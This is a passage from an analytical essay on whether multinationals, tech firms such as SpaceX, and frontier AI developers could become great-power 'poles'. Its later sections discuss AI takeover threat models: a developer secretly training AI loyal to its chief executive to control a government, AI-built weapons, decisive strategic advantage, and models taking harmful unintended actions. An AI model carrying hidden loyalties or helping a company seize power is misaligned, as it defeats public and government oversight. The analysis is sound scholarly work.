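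Ruggie's example was Disney's theme park in Shanghai. Disney gave the Chinese government a stake in the resort and in the company that manages it. In return, the government promised special protection against piracy of Disney's intellectual property, along with other concessions. Disney's chief executive called the result "authentically Disney and distinctly Chinese", and Ruggie took the phrase to describe two kinds of authority that limit but do not replace each other.

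The example is better evidence that states and firms coexist than that they are equals. China could keep Disney out and Disney could decline to build, so each had bargaining power. But Disney relied on Chinese officials and courts for the protection it won, and if they had stopped providing it, Disney could have done little except complain or leave. Ruggie did not claim that the two were equals. He told his audience that the growth of multinationals did not mean the demise of the state.

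His trade figure also needs some care because it combines the networks of a great many companies, many of which compete with each other. Multinationals could together organise most of the world's trade without any one of them being especially powerful, just as farmers together feed everyone. Polarity is about the strength of single units, so we can infer little about it from a figure for the whole class.

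Realists can object that property and contracts are only worth something if states enforce them. Ruggie agreed that earlier choices by states had made the private order possible, but he pointed out that no authority above the states could have prevented it from spreading, and none can fully govern it now. His argument uses Waltz's own premise, anarchy, to explain why private power could outgrow the reach of any single government.

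Governments have reasons to preserve this order, too. Ruggie reported that China, by then the third-largest home base of multinationals after the United States and the European Union, raised numerous objections at talks in Geneva on a treaty to regulate these firms under human rights law. He also thought President Trump's tariffs showed how hard it was to disentangle supply chains without hurting American businesses and consumers. This is evidence that disentangling them would do serious harm, but a government that was frightened enough might still accept that harm.

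### Comparing a company with a country

Claims about corporate power often compare the size of firms and states. Nye and Keohane noted that in 1965 about 85 companies each had annual sales larger than the gross national product of 57 members of the United Nations. In 2000, Sarah Anderson and John Cavanagh of the Institute for Policy Studies claimed that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations. Such claims remain common, as World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World* noted when it questioned Ian Bremmer's argument that technology companies rival states.

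Both comparisons set a company's sales against a country's output, which is a different kind of quantity. To explain the problem, De Grauwe and Camerman (2002), in *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?*, used the example of steel wire that goes into a tyre and then into a car. Suppose the steelmaker sells the wire for $10, the tyre company sells the tyres for $400 and the carmaker sells the car for $20,000, and nobody buys any other materials. Total sales are $20,410, which counts the tyres twice and the wire three times. GDP counts only the value each company adds, which is $10 for the wire, $390 for the tyres and $19,600 for the car. These sum to $20,000, the price of the finished car.

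General Motors ranks much lower against countries when it is measured by value added instead of sales. Its sales in 2000 were $184.6 billion, which would place it just below Austria in a ranking by GDP and ahead of Hong Kong, Poland and Denmark. De Grauwe and Camerman calculated its value added from its accounts as the sum of wages, depreciation and profits before tax. The total was $42.2 billion, which would place it between Hungary and Nigeria.

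Few companies published enough detail for this calculation, so for the rest De Grauwe and Camerman assumed that value added was 25 percent of sales for industrial companies and 35 percent for service companies. When they ranked countries and companies again, the number of corporations in the top hundred fell from 51 to 37, and only Walmart (44th) and Exxon (48th) made the top fifty. The fifty largest corporations together produced 4.5 percent as much as the fifty largest countries. In *Factoid watch* (2003), the economist John Quiggin called the method correct in principle, though the low ratio of value added to sales surprised him.

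The fixed ratios are crude and probably still overstate the value added of some companies. A discount retailer passes most of its revenue on to suppliers, so 35 percent is likely too high for Walmart. Enron, an energy trader that had gone bankrupt the month before the paper's date, ranks 77th with $25.2 billion because the method counts a quarter of its enormous reported sales as value added. The ratios could understate value added for today's technology companies, since a software firm keeps much more of each dollar of sales than a carmaker does. Making the comparison now would require calculating value added company by company.

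Even so, the largest company was far smaller than a great power. Walmart's estimated value added of $67.7 billion was about 0.7 percent of American GDP. Walmart would have had to be nearly forty times as large to match the 27 percent of Lind's median great power.

De Grauwe and Camerman also found that the sales of the fifty largest industrial companies grew slightly more slowly than the world economy between 1980 and 2000, and that about half of the 1980 group had dropped out by 2000. They took this turnover as a sign that corporate power is elusive, but acknowledged that size and power are only loosely related. A small company that is the only maker of a part may have more power over a government than Walmart does. The recount therefore refutes a bad argument for corporate power, but it doesn't refute Strange's.

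### From power to polarity

Nye and Keohane's test for whether an actor matters in world politics is easy to meet. The actor must be "somewhat autonomous", control substantial resources and have political dealings across borders. The Ford Foundation qualifies, as do some revolutionary movements. The test is a sensible way to decide whom to study, but it would be useless for counting poles because hundreds of actors would qualify. Nye and Keohane did not intend it for that purpose, and they wrote that states remained the most important actors and had a near monopoly on large-scale organised force.

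They also suggested a test of whether a company has become independent of its home state. A multinational is "geocentric" only when its leadership and behaviour show that it has lost all special ties to one or two countries. Few companies came close at the time. In 150 American multinationals of the 1960s, people from other countries made up 21 percent of the employees and 1.5 percent of the managers. The figures are old and the nationality of managers is only a rough indicator, but the test distinguishes companies that merely operate in many countries from those that have no special ties to any of them.

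Ruggie came closest to the language of poles at the end of his lecture, where he said that private authority "balances the power of the state system" just as states balance one another. The parallel is loose, because he was describing private law and business practice that limit what governments in general can do. None of the companies he mentioned was trying to offset a particular state's strength in order to survive, and he named no state arming or allying against a company.

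Still, these scholars showed that a count of poles is an incomplete measure of power. The fact that the world had two poles in 1965 does not explain why France was short of computers, and the number of great powers in 2018 does not show who set the terms of work for one worker in seven. Waltz could accept this, because he claimed to explain only a few large things. The literature on bargaining and structural power leaves open whether a firm could ever be a pole. It deals mostly with companies that sold oil, copper, cars and coffee and left their defence to governments. It does not rule out a company that could defend itself, but it gives no example of one.

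## The case that technology companies already act as powers in their own right

In October 2021 Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, claimed that a handful of large technology companies had begun to rival states for geopolitical influence. In "The Technopolar Moment", an essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, he urged readers to start thinking of the biggest ones "as similar to states". He chose the name to extend the usual list of polarities, writing in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (Bremmer, 2021), "Not unipolar, not bipolar, not multipolar, technopolar".

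### Sovereignty over digital space

Bremmer's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* summarises the argument. Technology companies built digital space and write its rules, and their algorithms affect what billions of people see and believe. They also run much of the infrastructure that governments need, such as cloud computing and payment systems. He called this sovereignty over a realm where states have little power. He thought earlier corporations had worked in physical space and through governments, but this fits the chartered companies poorly, since some of them governed territory themselves.

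Bremmer's main example was the aftermath of 6 January 2021, when supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Without any government ordering them to, Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used to organise. Bremmer wrote that Congress, by contrast, was powerless to respond. But Congress finished certifying the election before dawn the next morning, and Trump, though suspended from Twitter, commanded the armed forces for two more weeks. The companies had shown that they could deny their services even to a president. Facebook and Twitter later let him back, and in 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension.

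Bremmer also pointed out that when Russian hackers broke into American government agencies in 2020, Microsoft caught them before the National Security Agency did. The security firm FireEye, also a private company, was the first to disclose the breach. The episode is good evidence that the American government depends on companies for its defence, but poor evidence that the companies are separate powers, since they were adding to American strength, as a shipyard does.

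Bremmer sorted the companies by what they want from states. Globalists, such as Apple, want governments to leave them alone so they can sell everywhere. National champions, such as China's Tencent, serve the goals of their home state. Techno-utopians are led by founders, such as Elon Musk, who expect technology to replace the nation-state.

Each type had a matching future. If the globalists prevailed, companies would take control of digital space from governments and become truly global. If the national champions prevailed, the United States and China would fight a technological cold war with companies on each side. If the techno-utopians prevailed, a technological elite would take over providing public goods, and states would no longer be dominant. Companies would become powers in their own right only in the first and third futures.

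Bremmer conceded that technology companies' servers, data centres, money and staff are all on territory where states enforce their laws. Governments therefore had ways to control the companies, though he was unsure whether they would use them. This is a large concession about the companies' independence, because Waltz had already allowed that states may leave companies alone for decades.

Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) goes further, defining technopolarity as an order in which control over data, algorithms and servers determines sovereignty and influence, instead of territory and military might. This definition drops territory and military might from Waltz's list, and companies score close to zero on both. It doesn't show whether control over servers can substitute for military force, which is a factual question.

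### The revision of 2025

Bremmer (2025), in *The Technopolar Paradox*, reported that none of the three futures he had described had arrived. He wrote that China had taken total control of its technology companies, while in the United States private companies increasingly shaped national policy. Most other countries were under pressure to align with either China or the United States.

Bremmer argued that new technologies gave American founders who had once hoped to escape the state a reason to capture it. Social networks had grown with little government involvement, but rockets, AI and biotechnology can't expand without state support. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024, then ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut agencies and gained access to federal computer systems. Bremmer called this "a leveraged buyout" of the government.

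The revision gives up most of the claim about polarity. Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* says that the United States and China are the "two poles of concentrated power" that now shape the world, which is the same number Lind counts. The remaining claim is about who runs one of those poles. It would matter enormously to Americans if a few businessmen ran their government, but it would not change the number of units, which in Waltz's theory does not depend on who governs each state.

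Bremmer still held that American technology companies could destabilise foreign governments. But he added that Washington's backing made them more influential, and that other governments hesitated to regulate them partly because they feared American retaliation. Gilpin had made the same point about American multinationals of the postwar decades.

Some of the best evidence for this borrowing comes from *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a forum of essays in the *Review of International Studies* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues 2025). In it, the political scientist Erin Lockwood recounts how Musk's satellite internet service, Starlink, got permission to operate in small countries while he was at DOGE. The American ambassador to the Gambia pressed a minister there to license Starlink and implied that American aid might otherwise be cut. Lesotho offered a licence in the hope of goodwill from Washington.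 A satellite company with no connection to the White House would not have had this leverage in either country.

Musk left DOGE in May 2025, the month Bremmer's essay appeared, and was soon feuding with the president in public. Trump threatened to cancel his companies' contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. Musk withdrew his threat, but NASA's lawyers had to consider whether it counted as notice to end a contract. The government had about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX, Musk's company that makes rockets and runs Starlink, so each side could seriously harm the other. But a capture that ended within months is weak evidence of a lasting change in who runs the United States.

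### Starlink in Ukraine

The 2025 essay opens with the case of Starlink in Ukraine, which the revision does not weaken because Musk held no government post at the time. Starlink provides internet access through satellites in low orbit. By July 2025 SpaceX had more than 7,900 of them, about two-thirds of all active satellites, while its nearest rival, OneWeb, had about 650. These figures and the fullest account of the Ukraine case come from a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025).

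Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink stations, and Musk replied within ten hours that the service was on. SpaceX had already discussed the idea with the American government. SpaceX donated the first terminals, and other donors sent many more, including Poland, which bought about 25,000, roughly half the total, and pays their subscriptions. Ukrainian troops used the service to talk to commanders, fly drones and aim artillery. The government used it to reach state records that it had moved to the cloud. "The whole state was preserved," said Vadym Prystaiko, then Ukraine's ambassador to Britain.

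Two incidents, both reportedly in or around September 2022, gave Starlink its political reputation, and writers often merge them. In Crimea, Ukraine wanted coverage for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. Around Kherson, further north, Ukrainian troops lost their connection as they retook ground. Accounts differ on whether Musk switched coverage off or never switched it on.

| Account | Published | Place | What Musk did |
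|---|---|---|---|
| Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk | 2023 | Crimea | Ordered coverage switched off; Isaacson later conceded that this was flawed |
| Musk's reply to the book | 2023 | Crimea | Refused to switch coverage on where there had never been any |
| Bremmer | May 2025 | Crimea | Refused to extend coverage, despite pleas from the Pentagon |
| Reuters, in Insurance Journal | July 2025 | Kherson and part of Donetsk | Ordered existing coverage cut on or about 30 September 2022 |
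| Alina Utrata, in Atal and colleagues | December 2025 | Not given | Disabled access to thwart a planned counteroffensive |

Musk probably both refused the Crimean request and ordered the Kherson cutoff. He says himself that he refused the request. The evidence for the order comes from three unnamed people who knew of it. They told Reuters that Musk had an engineer at SpaceX's California offices cut the area off, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it, and Musk had written in March 2025 that "We would never do such a thing." The evidence for the outage itself is stronger, because two named Ukrainian specialists described it, though one said it lasted several hours and the other several days.

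Utrata cites a 2023 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow, so her account predates the Reuters findings, though it fits Kherson better than Crimea. Her description of Musk's motive is less well supported, because the people who knew of the order thought he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear strike, a fear some senior American officials shared.

Musk seems to have made both decisions himself. He had talked privately with Biden administration officials for weeks before the Kherson order, but no published account says they asked for it. Pentagon staff could not explain the outage when Ukrainians called in a panic. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed because of the blackout. Ukraine recaptured both Beryslav and the city of Kherson anyway.

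### The power to switch something off

Utrata uses the case to explain infrastructural power. Scholars usually describe two ways for a business to get what it wants from a government. It can lobby and donate, or it can threaten to invest elsewhere. Both require persuading an official to act. A company with infrastructural power can skip that step, as Musk could with Kyiv, because it runs a system the state depends on and can turn it off.

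The sociologist Michael Mann coined the term "infrastructural power" for the power states gain over their populations by providing services from the centre. Unlike Strange's structural power, Utrata's version of infrastructural power lets a technology company stop a particular army on a particular day.

The same dependence is common in cloud computing. Amazon's cloud business claimed in 2020 to serve more than 6,000 government agencies, including the CIA. According to Sarah Logan's essay in the forum, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have 63 percent of the world market. Utrata thinks that other companies might threaten to disable government systems to gain leverage. But the American police could reach the offices and executives of a company that disabled the CIA's computers, while Ukraine had no such hold over SpaceX. A company therefore has much more infrastructural power over a foreign customer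 than over its home state.

It also encourages customers to look for alternatives. Poland's foreign minister said that in wartime "you want duplicated systems", and Taiwan, which worries about Musk's business interests in China, is building its own satellite network. Alternatives take time to build, and an analyst told Reuters in 2025 that nothing could yet replace Starlink. Musk wrote the same year that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off."

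Even if he was right, that would not necessarily make SpaceX a pole. Turkey closed the straits into the Black Sea to Russian and Ukrainian warships in 2022, and nobody concluded that this made it a great power.

SpaceX can protect itself better than the companies in the earlier literature. Russia warned the United Nations in September 2022 that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" in space might become a legitimate target, and it has tried to jam Starlink. Musk says that SpaceX spends heavily on resisting the jamming, and the network is hard to disable because it has so many satellites. But SpaceX cannot strike back. If Russia has been deterred from attacking the satellites directly, it was more likely deterred by the United States than by SpaceX.

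### Who controlled the switch by 2026

A Pentagon official told Farrow that his department had met repeatedly about the 2022 cutoff and found that it had no contract to hold Musk to. The Pentagon signed one in mid-2023, which the research firm Quilty Space values at $537 million. In August 2025 the American government approved a possible sale of Starlink terminals and services to Ukraine under its Foreign Military Sales programme, according to *To se Putinovi líbit nebude* (2026), published by the Czech portal Centrum.cz. Adapting the system for weapons can also require an American export licence.

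SpaceX kept considerable discretion. In February 2026, after Fedorov had asked for restrictions, it cut off Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using in occupied territory. The cutoff did more damage to a major military power than anything Musk had done in 2022. Taradiuk and Zadorozhnyy (2026), in *Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia*, called the decision crucial to Ukraine's successes that year.

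Ukraine then asked for coverage over Russia so that it could strike missile launchers there. President Zelensky said his defence ministry had told him that Musk agreed and that only Trump's approval was missing. By his account, he persuaded Trump, then learned that Musk had not agreed, and Trump accused him of trickery. On 26 August Zelensky gave Musk one of Ukraine's highest honours. He also sought American help in changing Musk's mind, the Associated Press reported in *Zelenskyy gives Ukraine's Order of Freedom award to Musk* (2026).

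Four days later the *Financial Times* reported that Musk was open to the strikes but thought that the White House had to decide. Three sources told Taradiuk and Zadorozhnyy that he still opposed the strikes. A Ukrainian official told them that SpaceX had referred the question to the Trump administration, which had referred it back. Perhaps Musk had a veto that the president could not override, or perhaps each found it convenient to blame the other. A counterexample to Waltz would need an American order that Musk defied, and no account mentions one.

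In October 2026 the dispute moved to Starshield, SpaceX's version of the service for governments. Someone had capped its speed for Ukraine's military, which disrupted drone strikes and the defence of Kyiv against Russian drones. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network* attributed the restrictions to Musk. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), cited two American officials and a Western one who said the order came from inside the White House. According to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?*, Musk said the government owns and controls Starshield, so any limits are up to the military and ultimately the president. Trump said, "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon".

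If Reuters is right, the White House can now do through SpaceX what Musk did alone in 2022, and the power belongs at least partly to the home state. The CBS report, if correct, would be better evidence of corporate independence than anything from 2022, because it describes a businessman restricting a military system that, by his own account, his government controls. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the matter remains unsettled.

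### Drezner's reply, four years on

Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, answered Bremmer in late 2022 with *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*. He granted that technology companies have some independent effect on world politics but called it "bonkers" to think of them as states. He did not address the Kherson order, the strongest example against his view, because it had not yet been reported.

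Drezner's point about China has held up best. He cited a TikTok insider who said that Beijing would sooner see the company die than let Americans have its algorithms. By 2025 Bremmer agreed that even China's largest technology companies "serve at the pleasure" of President Xi Jinping. This concession undid half of his original argument, since his 2021 essay had counted Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the new powers.

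Drezner also noted that Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 even though this hurt companies such as Apple and Intel. The controls later became much broader, though chipmakers won some exceptions. In August 2025, Nvidia got permission to sell a weaker AI chip in China after its chief executive lobbied for it, but the company had to promise the American government 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia influenced the decision, but the government still had the authority to make it and to charge for it.

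The record is more mixed on Musk. Drezner described him as trying not to anger any government he could not safely ignore. He had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, he had interests in China, and the European Union's new Digital Services Act would apply to him. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, 120 million euros under that law. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had warned Musk to obey the law, from entering the country. Musk had become less exposed to European pressure, mainly because his own government was willing to retaliate on behalf of American companies.

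Drezner was wrong to treat Meta's falling share price as a sign that corporate power was fading, because the price more than recovered within two years. In the 2025 forum, he made a better argument based on turnover. None of the ten most valuable companies of 1980 were still in the top ten in 2025, whereas eight of the ten largest economies were. This improves on Waltz's bet that states would outlive firms, because polarity is about rank, and a company can survive for a century after losing its place at the top.

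### Technology companies in national strategy

Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, writing in the same forum, think that rivalry between the United States and China has made companies less independent of states than they once seemed. Since the 1970s, some scholars had argued that globalisation was creating a class of business owners whose interests no longer depended on any one country. But Washington and Beijing now compete to control chips, cloud computing and AI, so a company in these industries needs subsidies, contracts or permission from one of them.

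Taggart and Schindler describe two ways companies have responded to the rivalry between the United States and China. Apple tried to stay neutral and keep both markets, moving some production from China to India and Vietnam. Trump then attacked it for not bringing that production to the United States. Other companies have chosen to work with the American government. Intel, which was struggling, embraced the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and Palantir, SpaceX and OpenAI have sought defence work. Taggart and Schindler conclude that technology companies have become "strategic national assets".

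Their evidence is stronger for Apple and Intel than for Musk. They write that he threatened to restrict Starlink in Ukraine unless Kyiv signed a deal over its minerals, and they see this as a fusion of private technology with American strategy. But the Reuters article they cite was headlined "US could cut Ukraine's access to Starlink services over minerals". If Washington made the threat, the episode supports their argument better than their description of it does, because American negotiators were treating a private company's network as something they could withhold.

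Europeans face the same uncertainty about the cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised in April 2025 to shield the company's European operations from the Trump administration. Taggart and Schindler doubt that he could keep the promise, given what happened to Apple. Microsoft would show some independence if it kept serving a European government after receiving a lawful American order to cut that government off. Even a sincere commercial assurance doesn't show this.

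## The case that a frontier AI developer could become a pole

The companies in Bremmer's essays control particular services, and governments can still reach their staff, buildings and bank accounts. A newer argument concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models or ones close to them. In the short essay *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, says she thinks one of these companies could pull so far ahead that neither its rivals nor the American military could defend themselves against its AI. She does not call such a company a pole, but it would have a better claim to be one than any oil company or social network.

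### Cotra's argument

Cotra starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. This is already true in software security, where AI systems can find large numbers of flaws in important software, so developers rely on AI to find and fix them before attackers use them. She also predicts that auditors may need AI to detect fraud committed with AI, and that police may need drones to stop killers who use drones. She expects that every military will eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. A government that uses AI to patch its software is still far from that level of dependence.

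Good evidence supports her next premise, that no developer currently has a commanding lead. By June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, and their products were fairly interchangeable. Events since then suggest that a company can lose ground within a single quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Anthropic fell back relative to OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, partly because people disliked several of its models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

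Cotra also assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research, which rests partly on evidence and partly on forecast. Rai (2026) reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic told the American securities regulator that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its average engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company described a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Jack Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in *Import AI 455* that AI could already automate a major component of AI research.

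These figures show a real change in how engineers work, but they come from a company that was about to sell shares, and writing code is only part of research. Someone still has to choose the experiments, and experiments take time to run. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop about automating AI research, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI had become increasingly integral to the work of leading companies, but they attributed to "some observers" the further inference that full automation is on the way.

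The loop would keep strengthening only if it overcame diminishing returns, since researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Eth and Davidson argue from empirical evidence that it could do so once AI automates AI research (*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). Their evidence comes from research led by people, so applying it to research done without people is a forecast.

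The last premise is that a lead will then widen. Cotra sees "a good chance" that a company a few months ahead at what she calls AI research parity would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. She defines parity as the point at which taking AI away from AI research would slow it more than taking away all the people. The likelihood depends on what she calls takeoff speed, or how fast AI climbs from that level to one far beyond human ability. Nobody has observed such a climb, and without it the rest of the argument describes an industry of close competitors.

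Cotra describes two ways the leading AI company could gain power. It might sell its AI to the government until the police and armed forces could not do without it. If the company had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to its chief executive, he would then effectively control the government. Or the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

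Only the second would add a pole. The first would give the company control of an existing one, much as Bremmer described in 2025.

Cotra wants to prevent both outcomes. She suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking that they comply. These remedies work only if the government still has authority over the company, so she must think the company would escape this authority later, if at all.

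### What AI would add to a company's strength

Under Waltz's rule that capabilities must be judged together, no company with a single outstanding asset has so far qualified as a pole. Cotra's company might qualify by using its AI to develop the capabilities it lacked.

Labour would be the easiest of these to replace. Population matters to a great power because people work, pay taxes and fight. AI that could do any job done at a computer would give a company the equivalent of an enormous skilled workforce. The company could assign this workforce to research, administration or hacking, and the research might eventually produce weapons. Adam Segal, who directs the technology policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes a similar claim in *The AI Balance of Power*. He writes that developers with superintelligence, meaning AI better than people in every field,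 could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or build exotic weapons to seize power.

The evidence gets weaker at each step of the argument. AI already writes software and finds security flaws, so the claims about labour and cyber operations extend existing abilities. Nobody has yet shown that AI can design a weapon the American military couldn't counter, and such a weapon would still have to be manufactured. AI could also supply workers and perhaps administrators, but not taxpayers or land.

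Segal calls the leading developers powerful geopolitical actors in their own right, but he treats countries as the current poles. He describes AI as a bipolar field in which, as of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance for AI and China had about 15 percent. He also quotes OpenAI researchers who find it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. Like Ruggie's trade figure, however, that spending total combines companies that compete with one another.

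### How far ahead is far enough

Writers on AI call the extreme version of Cotra's lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals combined. A company could become a pole with much less, since most past great powers could not have conquered the world. A company that had such an advantage and used it would end the balance of power, because the system would no longer be anarchic.

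The best-known attempt to say how large such a lead must be is *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 project, a scenario of rapid AI progress. He thought that a 30-year lead in technology was not enough to conquer everyone else for much of history, but was enough during and after the Industrial Revolution. He conjectured, without data to confirm it, that faster progress shortens the necessary lead in proportion. If so, and if AI brings change 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution did, a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years would be enough. Companies often have leads of that length.

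Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a different mistake in his argument by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compared the leader and the follower to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the cars instead get most of their speed from a wind that pushes both equally, which represents discoveries that everyone can use, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

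Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, with capability measured in months of progress at today's pace. Each company's research speeds up once it reaches a certain capability level, which A has just reached and B will reach in three months. The table shows the capability gap between them a year from now under four assumptions. The last column shows how long A will have been past B's level by then.

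| Assumption (illustrative) | Gap in capability, in months of progress at today's pace | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| Research never speeds up | 3 | 3 months |
| Research doubles in speed once | 6 | 3 months |
| Research doubles in speed every quarter; companies share nothing | 48 | 3 months |
| As above, but B gets 90 percent of A's new progress at once and adds none of its own | 12 | about 3 weeks |

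If A's pace doubles each quarter and B gets none of A's discoveries, A makes 6, 12, 24 and 48 months' worth of progress in the four quarters, for a total of 90. B takes the first quarter to reach A's starting point and then makes 6, 12 and 24 months' worth, for a total of 42. If B gets most of A's discoveries, it ends the year at 78, a level A passed only three weeks earlier.

If AI research accelerates as Cotra fears and companies keep their discoveries secret, a three-month lead that hardly matters today could become something like a 48-month lead, such as that of an early 2026 model over a 2022 one. Clark reports METR's estimates of the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 30 seconds for a 2022 model and about 12 hours for one from early 2026. At that average pace, task length less than doubles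 in three months.

That would still be a lead in software. Kokotajlo did not expect a company to use such a lead to fight a war with the United States. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted that a major nation might gain a decisive advantage but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he had in mind a company taking over the American government by using AI to improve its lobbying and activism, with "maybe some skullduggery". Like Cotra's first route, this would give the company control of an existing pole.

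### Anthropic against Waltz's list

Anthropic is the easiest developer to measure against the first rank because it published its finances in October 2026, before selling shares on the stock market. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) noted that OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year.

Anthropic has almost nothing under the first heading, population and territory. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that it had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Every member state of the United Nations has more people than that. Anthropic governs no land, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) points out that the San Francisco address it gave as its principal office is really a mail drop.

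Anthropic's economic weight is growing fast from a low base. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). This is a run rate of about $68 billion a year, though quarterly figures in such filings are normally unaudited. Even if all of it counted as value added, it would be about 0.2 percent of American GDP, while the median great power on Lind's list had a GDP 27 percent as large as the leader's. Anthropic's actual value added is lower because much of its revenue goes to suppliers. Computing and infrastructure cost 55 percent of revenue in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

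A defender of corporate poles could answer that growth matters more than size. Revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter, and at that quarterly rate it would pass a quarter of today's American GDP in a little over three years. But growth had already slowed by two-thirds, from about 150 percent the quarter before. Growing that large would require AI to take over a large part of the world's work, and whether it will is in dispute.

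Anthropic's resources consist mostly of money and contracts. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $81.3 billion in November by selling shares. It had also committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists commitments of at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, over seven to ten years. All three resell Claude and compete with Anthropic, and Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX's AI business, a rival developer, for up to $120.5 billion.

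The company's models can find flaws in important software, a cyber capability that an intelligence agency would value. But the company has no soldiers or weapons, so it scores zero on Lind's measure of military spending. The median great power had a military budget 48 percent the size of the leader's. Using the models to attack a government would also be a crime in the country where the company's staff live.

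Anthropic does better on political stability and competence. Its seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the vote, so outside shareholders cannot overrule them on most questions. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as a way to keep the company responsible to the public as well as to investors. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Either way, a small group can decide quickly, which the European Union cannot do.

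Anthropic's command over its models is less secure. The first risk factor in its prospectus is that the models have behaved in unintended ways and may do so again, including by taking harmful actions that nobody directed. A state whose army sometimes acted without orders would have a serious weakness. Anthropic would have a similar one, and it would grow as the company relied on AI for more of its work.

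Anthropic is therefore very far from the first rank in late 2026, and its competitors differ only in detail. Google owns much of the computing power that Anthropic has to rent, but it has no army either. This is consistent with Cotra's argument, since she claims only that a company's position could change quickly after AI research parity. Whether it could depends on how hard it would be to turn a lead in software into the other items on the list.

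### Chips, electricity and data centres

A developer's AI workforce would run on computers that mostly belong to other companies and are located within states' territory. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, note that a government could cut a developer off from the electricity grid, restrict its access to chips or require it to use data centres under government control. They describe the grids as state-owned, but most American utilities are private, so Washington would have to order the owners to cut off the power. The effect on the developer would be the same.

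Commercial suppliers can also withdraw. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that from 2027, Anthropic's deal with SpaceX can end on 90 days' notice. Most of Anthropic's suppliers have reasons to stay, since they earn large sums from it and several own part of it. But if one of them broke its contract, Anthropic would have to go to court, and so would again depend on a state.

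The best answer to this objection is that a software-driven speed-up needs few new chips. If AI finds better ways to train AI, a company could improve rapidly on the computers it already rents, before a supplier or an official understood what was happening. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* takes the similar view that a mainly software-driven intelligence explosion raises the risk of one government or developer gaining a decisive advantage.

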